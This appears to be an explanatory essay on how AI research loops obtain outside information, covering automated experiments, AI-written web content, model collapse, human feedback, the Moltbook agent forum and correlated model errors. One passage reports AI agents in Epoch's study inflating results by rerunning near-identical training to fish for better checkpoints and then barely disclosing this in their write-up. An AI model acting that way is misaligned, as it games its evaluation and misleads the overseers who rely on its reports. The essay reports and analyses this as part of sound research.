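张 reports that in a screen involving the protein myoglobin, Google's laboratory system identified what looked like a better molecule, but control experiments showed that it didn't really recognize its target. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. The report gives no numbers, so this is an anecdote, but it illustrates why a result without a control can be outside information about the wrong thing. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes a similar loop of hypotheses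 and experiments on yeast, also without trial counts.

### Training runs as experiments

Experiments on AI models are much easier to automate, because they need only code and chips. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which agents, based on 18 models, tried to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps and knew that a better one existed, but had no internet access. The human record was 2,600 steps.

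Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap. Only two other models closed more than 40%. These results are best cases, since Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising after about a day. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), a similar loop improved all three training recipes it started from.

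Most of what a training run returns is computed information, even though the run looks like an experiment. The agents had the code, the data and the random seed, which almost completely determine the result. But chips don't always calculate identically, so repeating a run with the same seed gives a slightly different result. Prime Intellect deliberately didn't mention this, and the agents discovered it in 42 of about 100 runs. Since this noise is much smaller than the difference between seeds, they could compare two methods on the same seed and detect smaller improvements with the same amount of compute.

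Even so, running the experiment was necessary, because the agents' shortcuts weren't reliable. One part of the training method adjusts a matrix so that it stretches all directions by about the same factor, ideally 1. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, simulated this part separately. The standard settings gave factors between 0.68 and 1.13, while Kimi found settings that kept them between 0.999 and 1.001. In real training, Kimi's settings did slightly worse (a loss of 3.28895 against 3.28684, where lower is better). The simulation was built on the assumption that factors closer to 1 are better, so it couldn't test that assumption.

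For the natural brake argument, this is another case of a sealed loop that keeps improving. People supplied the data, the starting method and the goal, and the agents then made progress for days without new information from outside.

### Results that a loop doesn't use

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports a much less impressive outcome. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a new training technique. Their techniques were compared with SDPO, a recent method that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

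Fable 5 therefore did well in the speedrun and failed in Epoch's study, both times without the internet. Epoch provided much more computing time than the speedrun, where eight chips running for 8.7 days come to at most 1,700 chip-hours, so a lack of experiments doesn't explain the failure. The tasks also differed. In the speedrun, agents could get far by combining and tuning known techniques, and a single number showed whether each change helped, while Epoch asked for a new technique that beats a strong existing one. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the same distinction between narrow tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended research. In its two case studies, agents worked on the questions of unpublished papers and did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

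Both of Epoch's models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned it in its final write-up.

If an agent runs a useless method ten times and the scores differ only by chance, the best score will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true score. The mean of all ten has a typical error of only 0.3 standard deviations. So the ten runs contain enough information to show that the method is useless, but reporting only the best one discards that information. Prime Intellect guarded against this by accepting a record only if the average of eight runs, on seeds the agent couldn't change, was good enough.

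An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate result. Epoch tested two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and neither matched the paper's score. One of them, Fable 5.1, tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Those experiments tested only its own implementation, and a good method can easily fail when it is implemented badly. Prime Intellect saw weaker models make this mistake often. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique because of bugs in its own code.

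Despite these failures, agents can learn something from feedback. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 either one continuous 12-hour run or six separate two-hour runs on 17 long tasks, and counted only the best result. Both setups had the same total time to find a good result by chance, but the continuous run scored 43.0 and the separate runs 36.1, so the agent must have used some of what it had learned.

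Most individual results still brought no noticeable improvement. In one of the benchmark's tasks, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reproduce the published analysis of the first gravitational wave ever detected. It submitted 224 attempts in 12 hours, and only 27 raised its best score noticeably. The agent had the detector's recordings from the start, so its only new information was the scores, which measured how closely it matched the published analysis and added nothing about the black holes.

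More feedback doesn't always help either. *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) had agents work out a hidden judge's preferences from a limited number of scores. Fable 5 did better than every other model when scores were scarce, but it didn't improve when given the most scores and ended up around the level of the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Poor use of feedback may not hold agents back for long, because they are quickly getting better at using it. On 18 *EdgeBench* tasks where models start out about equally badly, a model from April 2026 improved roughly eight times as much in two hours as one from September 2025. Epoch AI also has models play a board game ten times, with eight games for learning and two for the score. Its first analysis was titled "AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice". Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*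 reports that three models have since improved substantially over the ten games, including Fable 5.2, a successor to the model that failed Epoch's research test.

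## Is the web an outside source when AI writes part of it?

Web search seems to be the easiest way to bring outside information into a loop, because people and instruments add new facts to the web all the time. An agent that can't run an experiment can often read about one there. But AI systems now write a good part of the web, so the agent may be reading text that it or a similar model recently published.

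### What a search can return

Suppose an agent is planning Monday's route for the delivery van and searches the web for anything useful.

| What the agent finds | Did the loop lack it? | Could the loop have computed it? | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge shut last week, after the model's training ended | Yes | No | Outside information |
| The hospital's loading bay has shut at noon for years, but the model never learned this | Yes | No | Outside information |
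| A well-known method for ordering the stops, which the model learned in training | No, though it may not have recalled it | Yes | At most computed information |
| A page that AI wrote | Depends on where the content came from | Depends on the same thing | Anything from nothing to outside information |

A fact's age doesn't affect whether it counts as outside information. The loading bay's hours and the news about the bridge both count, because neither was already in the loop.

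What the agent finds must also be relevant to the route and affect the plan, so news of a bridge in another town doesn't count, and neither does a notice that the agent ignores.

The last row has no fixed answer because the four questions are about where the facts came from, and you can't determine that just from knowing that AI chose the words.

### How much of the web AI writes

The largest study covers all languages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies part of the public web about once a month. They drew 20,000 domains from each of 71 crawls, took extra pages from the best-connected sites to compare them with the rest, and reweighted the results to match the whole crawl.

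*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, uses simple random samples of 10,000 English pages per crawl from the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the Internet Archive's oldest copy of each page, so it measures new pages rather than everything online.

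| Study | Pages counted | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026, with a date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, new around mid-2025 | 35% |

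All three studies rely on AI detectors, which make mistakes in both directions. Open Pangram, the main detector in the largest study, catches about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text. It also flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when hardly any AI text was online. The basic correction is

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate).

If the detector flags 25% of a set of pages, the true share is (25 − 4.5)/(72.5 − 4.5), or about 30%. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this correction, with separate error rates by language, page length and kind of site. Their range for the whole web, 22.9% to 24.4%, is probably too narrow. Nobody has a labeled sample of real AI-written web pages, so the catch rates come from test collections. The second detector was hardly better than chance on web pages, so the estimate depends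 mostly on Open Pangram, which catches only 36% of AI text in other languages.

The gap between 33% and 10% for English pages is surprising, because both studies used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. Pew's 10% is a raw count, but correcting it for detector error would raise it only to about 13%. The choice of pages probably matters more. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excluded 42% of the captured pages. If the short pages contain no AI text, 33% of the longer pages is 19% of all pages, and a detector that misses more than a quarter of those AI pages would flag about 14% of all pages. The Pew study also seems to have used a stricter cutoff. Pew reports that Open Pangram flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT.

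The best estimate of AI text's share of new English pages is a little over a third as of mid-2025. Pew's figure of 35% is consistent with this, although only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and those may not be typical. The share is probably higher now, since AI text's share of the web as a whole has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year in the two years before.

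Companies tend to report more AI writing. *The uneven rise* cites the marketing company Graphite, which counted nearly half of English articles as written by AI. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) cites Ahrefs, which sells search tools and found AI content in 74% of new pages. Graphite's count leaves out the many pages that aren't articles, and Ahrefs's can include pages that a person mostly wrote.

Sites differ widely from these averages. AI text appears on 27.5% of pages in the least-connected tier of domains and 11.6% in the most central tier. It appears on 29.5% of .com pages but about 6% of .gov and .edu pages. An agent looking for an official notice is therefore less likely to encounter AI text than one looking for product reviews.

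The sources that AI search tools cite show a similar pattern. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) classified 42.7% of ChatGPT's sources as AI-generated in June 2026. Druck and Smith work for Graphite and used a different detector, but much of the difference is probably due to the questions they asked. Most were about the best product, business or place, and marketers have good reason to mass-produce pages on those topics.

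### How a loop closes through the web

A loop runs through the web when one model publishes a page, a search engine indexes it, and another model reads it and publishes its own version. The published pages are part of the loop's state, so reading them back adds no outside information, even if the models have deleted their own copies.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, built a miniature web of this kind, starting with a pool of 20 posts about cryptocurrencies. In each of 60 rounds, three small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral each read a random half of the posts, wrote one sentence about Bitcoin's prospects and added it to the pool. AI text made up more than half of the pool after seven rounds and about 90% at the end.

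The researchers turned the answers into vectors and measured the distances between the three models' average vectors. A combined measure of these distances fell from over 20 to around 5. At first, one model mentioned a price of about $30,000, another named PayPal and Tesla, and the third brought up new stablecoins. By the end, all three predicted mainstream adoption "while facing market volatility and security concerns".

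Wang and colleagues conclude that the network had used up the information in the original posts. But all 20 posts were still in the pool, and the models had just stopped including that information in their answers. Each model also read ten posts at the start and about a hundred at the end, and summaries of larger samples vary less. The study has no control in which the pool fills with people's posts instead, so we can't tell how much of the convergence came from AI text.

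For a mathematical analysis, they replaced each language model with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves. The simplest version has two fixed curves, centered on −5 and 5, and a model can change only the weight it gives to each. Every round, each model adds three random points to the pool and reads k points, which is half the pool. Apart from a small correction, each point a model reads moves its weights, on average, 1/k of the way toward the average of the weights that generated the pool.

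If two models give the upper curve weights a and b, and the pool's average weight is m, the expected gap between them after one point is

[(1 − 1/k)a + m/k] − [(1 − 1/k)b + m/k] = (1 − 1/k)(a − b).

After k points, the gap is (1 − 1/k)ᵏ times its original size, which is close to 1/e, or 0.37, when k is large. So two models that start with weights of 80% and 30% are 18 percentage points apart after one round and 0.3 after five. The proof is only a sketch and assumes that the pool starts empty and the curves hardly overlap, but the models also converged in all five 200-round simulations.

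The pool's average m cancels out of this calculation, so the models would converge just as fast if the pool were filled with accurate news. We should therefore expect models to converge whenever they read the same material, whether or not the loop is closed.

### What happens when models retrieve AI text

Druck and Smith tested newer models on 1,019 questions. In their most realistic setup, a model answered a question ten times using search results, expanded one answer into an article, and added the article to the searchable pool before the next round. They counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers listed the same items or, for questions without lists, were paraphrases of one another. Across three setups, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. Without the added articles, the answers didn't collapse.

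For example, GPT-5.2 at first gave ten different answers about the best Twitch streamers. One new article then replaced an original source in each round, and by the fifth round all ten answers named the same people. Nine separate runs ended with different lists, so chance played a large part in which streamers stayed on the list, as it does in the coin loop.

AI authorship alone didn't cause the collapse. About 40% of the original sources for the product and business questions were already AI-written, but only about 3% of those questions had collapsed at the start. The models cited articles based on their own answers 39% of the time, compared with 9% for other AI-written pages and 7% for human-written ones. These articles answered the questions more directly, but even among sources with top ratings for directness, relevance and organization, the models cited 38% of their own and 13% of the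 others. Druck and Smith can't tell whether the models cited their own articles more often because of the content or the style. The simulations also left out everything that other people would publish in the meantime.

Answers can be narrower without being less accurate. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, collected ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions, then had a small model write up to 20 new articles per question by combining those results. When AI articles made up 67% of the pool, they took about 80% of the top ten places, but the share of correct final answers stayed between 68% and 71%.

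The AI articles were correct more often than their sources, 67% of the time against 52%. Combining several pages can cancel out some of their mistakes, much as a majority vote does. The writing model may also have known some of the answers. Most of this gain is computed information. But the questions had fixed answers, so the test couldn't show what happens when the facts change. If the bridge reopens tomorrow, summaries of last week's pages will be wrong about it, however many there are.

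Yu and colleagues also tested articles in which a model had deliberately swapped in false names and numbers. With a standard keyword-based ranking method, these articles took 19% to 24% of the top ten places in the later rounds, while a language model ranker kept nearly all of them out. The language model ranker protects against errors it can detect, but it may miss convincing mistakes about events after its training.

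Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages on the real web were 33% more similar in meaning to one another than other pages. They found no significant fall in factual accuracy as AI text spread.

### Tracing a claim to its source

AI-written text can carry outside information when it draws on a sensor, an experiment or a person's report. For example, GPT-5's notes on the protein experiments described yields that a laboratory had measured. *Technohybridism* cites an estimate that about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases was AI-assisted by late 2024, but a press release can still report a vote correctly if a model helped draft it.

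Suppose the agent planning the van's route finds five AI-written pages about the bridge. The first is a notice on the town council's website, which a chatbot drafted from an engineer's report. The engineer had read a sensor that measures a crack in the bridge. A news site's model rewrote the notice, a travel site's model rewrote the news story, and two other sites copied the travel page word for word. All five pages report that the bridge is shut. The travel page and its copies add that the detour takes 20 minutes, a number the travel site's model made up.

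The travel page is an outside source about the bridge. If the bridge were sound, the sensor would have given a different reading, the engineer would have written a different report, and the pages would have been different too. But the page is not an outside source about the detour, because it would still give 20 minutes if the detour took 40.

Each rewrite can lose some of the information. If the notice is always right, the agent starts out thinking the bridge is equally likely to be open or closed, and each rewrite has a 5% chance of reversing the answer, then the notice provides 1 bit, the news story 0.71 bits and the travel page 0.55 bits.

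The travel page is right about 90% of the time, which justifies odds of 9.5 to 1, and the two copies don't change those odds. An agent that mistook the three identical pages for independent reports would arrive at odds of about 860 to 1. If the 20-minute figure had come from a route plan the agent published last month, the agent would be treating its own guess as confirmation.

An AI detector wouldn't help here, because it would flag the accurate notice along with the invented detour. As Druck and Smith point out, it would also miss an article written by a person who took the facts from a chatbot's answer. Following a page's links back is more useful, when it has any. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant drop in outbound links as AI text spread, but a link can just as easily lead to another copy as to a source.

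For the natural brake argument, this means that a high share of AI text doesn't by itself cut agents off from the world. Agents that search the web are in a closed loop about the bridge only if nothing they read and use traces back to its present condition. One accurate notice that they use, even one written by a chatbot, is enough to open the loop.

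## When does input from people or other models count as new?

People can give a loop information that no search or experiment would reveal, such as what they want. In the earlier example, a thousand rounds of debugging couldn't show an agent whether the shopkeeper prefers cautious delivery dates. She could settle it in one sentence, but different sentences from her would add different things:

| Kind of input | Example | What the loop learns |
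|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Give every customer a delivery date." | What counts as success, but nothing about the roads |
| Preference | "I'd rather promise Friday than miss Thursday." | How she weighs one outcome against another |
| Fact | "The van is at the garage until Wednesday." | Something about the world, if she is right |
| Correction | "Not Tuesday. Thursday." | That an answer was wrong and what should replace it, but not why |
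| Choice | She picks one of four drafts. | At most 2 bits, mostly about her taste |

As with a verifier's verdict, each is worth less if the agent could have predicted it.

The shopkeeper's preferences originate with her, but she can only report facts about the van. As with a web page, whether those facts count as new depends on where she got them.

### Choices that steer a training loop

The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and users enlarge the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB contains these enlarged pictures, so a model that trains on it learns from people's choices even though they weren't trying to teach it. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when this kind of training is repeated for many rounds in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

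In the theory, each picture x has a reward r(x), which stands for how much people like it. A user who sees K pictures picks one, with probability proportional to e^(r(x)), and the next model trains only on the picks. When K is very large, each round multiplies the probability of each picture by e^(r(x)) and rescales the total to 1. After t rounds the factor is e^(t·r(x)), so pictures that people like even slightly more eventually dominate. The same formula describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of fitting chatbots to people's ratings, when the penalty for changing the model gets weaker every round.

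Suppose a model draws planes and cars equally often, and a user who sees one of each picks the plane two times out of three. If the user chooses from four pictures at a time and the model is retrained on the picks, planes make up 63% of its output after one round, 94% after five and more than 99% after ten. By then the choices provide almost no information, because nearly every set of four contains only planes.

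Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r(x) rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, and that the variance eventually vanishes. Differences in how well people like the pictures therefore drive the improvement, which eventually removes those differences. The loop ends with the pictures people like best among those the first model could already make. Like the interpreter in Strozzi's experiment, a person who only chooses among the model's outputs can't add something the model never produces.

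The main experiment used an image classifier in place of people. In each round, the model generated 50,000 small pictures and the loop kept 2,500, favoring those that the classifier rated as planes. Within ten rounds, the output had collapsed to planes. Another run favored any picture that the classifier was confident about. The ten picture classes still became increasingly unequal, although the selection rule didn't favor any particular class. When real pictures made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly equal and the reward still rose.

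The choices bring in outside information only about the choosers' taste. Ferbach and colleagues note that, according to its documentation, one dataset of rated pictures had mostly Western, educated and well-off raters. Some people may also deliberately choose badly, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data failed to protect a loop against them.

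### People who repeat what AI told them

Suppose the shopkeeper asks a chatbot how long deliveries to the hospital take, gets the answer "40 minutes", and types it into a form that her planning agent reads. The answer reaches the agent as a fact from a human, but it is the chatbot's guess. If she had asked the driver before filling in the form, the same "40 minutes" would have been outside information.

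An agent usually can't tell which of these happened. Suppose the chatbot is right 70% of the time, and people pass on three quarters of its answers unchecked. They check the rest and discard every wrong one. They therefore pass on 92.5% of the answers, and about 76% of those are right (0.7 divided by 0.925). Human approval has raised the chance that an answer is right by only about six percentage points. If people had checked every answer, all the answers they passed on would be right.

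People can also absorb a model's ideas without copying its words. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports early evidence that the range of concepts in users' messages about values shrank faster after updates to the GPT models they were talking to. A feedback loop between people and models could explain this, but an update can also change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models such a loop for writing style, in which writers adapt to a model that later trains on their texts.

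Whether people or AI come up with the ideas first seems to matter a lot. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports an experiment in which people either came up with ideas themselves and had AI polish the wording, or started from AI's ideas. People's own ideas kept nearly all their variety after the polishing, with only the style converging, whereas starting from AI's ideas narrowed the range of ideas.

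### Moltbook, a forum for AI agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum meant only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and posted manifestos against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) argues that people were behind most of this, though many observers took it as a sign of how AI agents behave without human direction. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts ran them. Journalists also found a flaw that let people post directly as any agent.

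Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over 14 days, and tried to separate the agents by the timing of their posts. The agents run on OpenClaw, which wakes each one at regular intervals, at least four hours apart on Moltbook, to read the forum and decide whether to post. A person can also make an agent post at any time. Li therefore took the gaps between each agent's posts and divided their standard deviation by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours score about 0.2, while gaps of half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14 hours score well above 1.

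| Score | Li's interpretation | Agents | Share of scored agents | Share of all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Ambiguous | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| None (fewer than five posts) | Unknown | 46,094 | | 82.4% |

The often-quoted 15.3% and 54.8% thus describe fewer than a fifth of the agents, and nobody knows the true status of any of them. The score can also be misleading in both directions. An agent that wakes exactly every four hours but posts only half the time, at random, scores 0.7, which counts as ambiguous even if no human ever intervenes. Conversely, the agents that Li counts as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, though a four-hour cycle allows only six visits. Some of them may have been scripts that a person had set to post at fixed times.

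Li supports the method mainly with a natural experiment. A security breach took Moltbook offline, and when it came back, every owner had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-run agents returned first, which would mean the score detects human involvement.

This support is weaker than it looks. Elsewhere the paper says the opposite, that the regular agents resumed before human operators re-engaged. All agents needed a person to log them in, so an early return mainly shows that an owner was paying attention. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the stated start and end times are about 68 hours apart. The shutdown may also have distorted the scores, because Li describes removing only gaps under one second. An agent that posted every four hours for five days, with a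 68-hour gap in the middle, would score about 1.9 and count as human-influenced.

Li also traced six viral themes to their first posts, none of which came from a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the six first posters had a timing score, and four agents picked at random from those with scores would have had a 51% chance of including none from the autonomous group. Posts against humanity fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of the total after the shutdown, which Li takes as a sign that people had been driving them. But the phrase "my human", which the forum's own instructions to agents had suggested, also fell almost fourfold.

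In threads that human-influenced agents started, replies quickly got shorter. The opening posts averaged 119 words, the replies 65 and the replies to those 16. In threads from autonomous agents, the averages were 67, 68 and 38. Li fitted exponential curves to these numbers and got half-lives of 0.58 and 0.72 reply levels, so the excess length halves in less than one level. The analysis is based on 267 threads and measures length rather than influence, and even a two-word reply like "do it" can pass on a human's idea.

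There is other evidence of human involvement. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that activity peaked during American and European business hours. Li also found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the first part of the study. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, so the same operator probably ran them. People probably shaped much of Moltbook, even though the percentages aren't reliable.

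But timing only shows who triggered a post, not whether it contained anything new. A person who presses a button to make an agent post adds almost nothing, while an agent that wakes on schedule and writes about its owner's files brings in outside information without any human action. In the agents' posts, Brach and colleagues found passwords and access keys that no model could have worked out from the rest of the forum.

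### What a second model adds

A second model adds only what it learned or observed that the first didn't. Suppose model A answers yes-or-no questions about the town and is right 90% of the time, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct. Each answer then provides 0.53 bits. Model B is just as accurate. The value of asking B as well depends on how many of its errors it shares with A:

| | Errors are independent | B repeats 8 of A's 10 errors |
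|---|---|---|
| Errors by A that B contradicts, per 100 questions | 9 | 2 |
| Chance that an answer is right if both agree | 98.8% | 91.7% |
| Information that B adds per question | 0.21 bits | 0.03 bits |

If A and B make mostly the same errors, B's agreement raises confidence in A's answer from 90% to less than 92%. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so someone has to check the answers another way.

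Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that covers the cases in between. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

For two models with 10% error rates, this gives a shared error rate of 1% at a correlation of zero and 8% at 0.78, as in the table. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, reading each model's verdicts from its internal activity. Choosing the second model from a different family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. With 10% error rates, that would reduce shared errors only from 4.2% to 3.3%. In their data, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, but it rose slightly when they read the verdicts another way.

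Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when they came from different companies, so better models don't automatically give more independent second opinions.

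Adding more opinions soon stops helping if their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. If k judges have an average error correlation φ, they are worth about k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation would raise this to at most 2.6. When all nine agreed, their answer still differed from the majority of 100 people 9% of the time, though some of the questions were ambiguous. Human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but this estimate is rough because it treats people as interchangeable.

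A group of models can produce correct answers that a majority vote doesn't select. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right. The best single model scored 90.5%, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. An outside verifier could recover some of the difference, but it couldn't help where every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models in a test failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about twice as many as the overlap between pairs of models would suggest. Chen also found that, among models of similar quality, combining ones that fail on different questions works better than asking one model repeatedly.

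The evidence of overlap is more disputed for open-ended questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models often give very similar answers, sometimes with whole phrases in common. In its best-known example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers fell into two main groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the rest included many other images, and time was one of the least varied of 12 topics. They also found that answers to the same prompt often pass the original study's test for similarity even when they express different ideas, although answers in the original study still passed it two to three times as often. Neither study collected human answers for comparison, so we don't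 know whether people's answers would be more varied. The overlap fits Kong and colleagues' finding that mixing three different models didn't broaden a conversation.

Models that read one another's work also lose independence. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes the AI Village, where 27 agents share a chat and documents. An agent that finds a gap in its notes may invent an explanation, which others can write down and base decisions on. The agents' agreement then adds no evidence, as with the copied travel pages.

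### Teachers and networks

A weaker model can still learn a great deal from a stronger one. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, mention Phi-3, a small language model that performs well for its size and relies heavily on text from larger models.

Suppose the teacher has 800 of 1,000 facts about a town and the student has 600, with 550 in common. The teacher can give the student 250 new facts, and the student can give the teacher 50. These facts are outside information for the one that receives them. But if we count the two as a single loop, it had 850 facts from the start, and no exchange between them can add the other 150. A teacher can also pass on worked solutions, which are computed information that the student might have taken very long to find. But the better the student learns, the more of the teacher's mistakes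 it will share, so it becomes less useful for checking the teacher's answers.

The information a model has received since training can matter more than how it was trained. An exact copy of the planning agent has new information if it has just phoned the hospital, while a rival company's model that uses the same old map may have none.

Wei and colleagues studied larger networks, where each model trains repeatedly on its own real data and on output from the others. Take two models that predict delivery times in different towns, where the real averages are 4 and 10 days. If each trains half on its own real data and half on the other's output, they settle at 6 and 8 days. Each has learned something about the other's town, but now gives worse predictions for its own. If three quarters of the data comes from the other model, they settle at about 6.6 and 7.4. (Labeling each example with its town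 would let the models keep the two averages apart.)

Wei and colleagues proved that, in networks with equal links in both directions, the variance between the models shrinks by at least a factor of (1 + λμ)², where λ is the ratio of synthetic to real data and μ measures how tightly the network is connected. In the two-town case, λ is 1 and μ is 2, so the variance shrinks by a factor of 9 and the gap by a factor of 3, from 6 days to 2. The formula assumes that each model reproduces the average of its training data exactly.

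In experiments with four image generators, one had real pictures of all ten classes, and each of the others had only two or three, such as cats and deer. The generators' outputs became more alike as the share of synthetic data rose and the links between generators became denser. When each generator was trained on its own output instead, their outputs stayed different, but partly because the generators became unstable. Differences between models therefore don't prove that each has something useful to contribute.

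Stability depends on how errors spread through the network. Each model multiplies a small error in its incoming data by an amplification factor, and the result is weighted by how much the next model uses its output. Wei and colleagues' guarantee of stability requires the product of these amplification factors and weights around every closed path to be below 1. Suppose two models each train on their own real data and the other's synthetic data, with no other sources. If their amplification factors are 0.8 and 1.1, the product is 0.88 and an error dies out. If the factors are 1 and 1.1, the product is 1.1 and the guarantee no longer applies, although the network might still be stable.

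*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) presents evidence that dissimilar models training on their shared output can correct some of one another's errors. The main experiments used very small models from two families.

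## How fast can outside information arrive compared with the loop?

A phone call to the hospital takes a minute, while a round of the protein experiments at Ginkgo took about a month. Both channels bring outside information into a loop, but the agents have much more time to write while they wait for the experiments. A channel's *latency* is the delay between a question and its answer, and its *bandwidth* is the number of useful bits it delivers per unit of time.

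A slow channel can still carry a lot of information. The protein laboratory tested about 4,700 recipes per round. If true yields typically differ by 30% between recipes and each measurement is off by 8.5%, the standard formula for bell-shaped variation, ½ log₂(1 + (30/8.5)²), gives 1.9 bits per recipe. That comes to nearly 9,000 bits a round, or 12 bits an hour, though the real figure is lower because the results from similar recipes partly overlap. By contrast, a shopkeeper who answers yes-or-no questions within a minute, but only five a day, supplies at most 5 bits a day.

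Only useful bits count toward bandwidth. Suppose the sensor on the cracked bridge sends a 16-bit reading every second, which is 57,600 bits an hour. The agent planning the van's route only needs the bridge's status, open or closed, and it already has the status from an hour ago. If the chance of a change within the hour is 1%, an hour of readings gives the agent 0.08 bits of useful information on average. An engineer studying the crack would get far more useful information from the same readings.

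The amount of text a model reads can also overstate how much new information it gets. Google DeepMind (2024) describes a demonstration in which its Gemini model searched a collection of 200,000 papers and extracted specific data from the relevant ones within a day. A model that trained on many of those papers already holds some of what it retrieves.

The table compares several waits with the amount that one agent could write in the meantime, assuming a speed of 50 tokens a second.

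| Channel | Case | Time | Tokens one agent could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code run | One scored attempt at the gravitational wave task in *EdgeBench* (224 in 12 hours) | 3.2 minutes | 10,000 |
| Human reply | A shopkeeper who reads her messages once a day (assumed) | 12 hours on average | 2.2 million |
| Retrieval | Data from the relevant part of 200,000 papers, Google DeepMind | Up to a day | Up to 4.3 million |
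| Training experiments | Fable 5's whole series in Prime Intellect's speedrun | 8.7 days | 38 million |
| Laboratory | One round of Smith and colleagues' protein experiments | About a month | 130 million |

These cases involve very different amounts of work, so their figures are only roughly comparable. The code figure includes the time the agent spent preparing each attempt, and an ordinary web search takes seconds.

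### A hundred agents and one experiment

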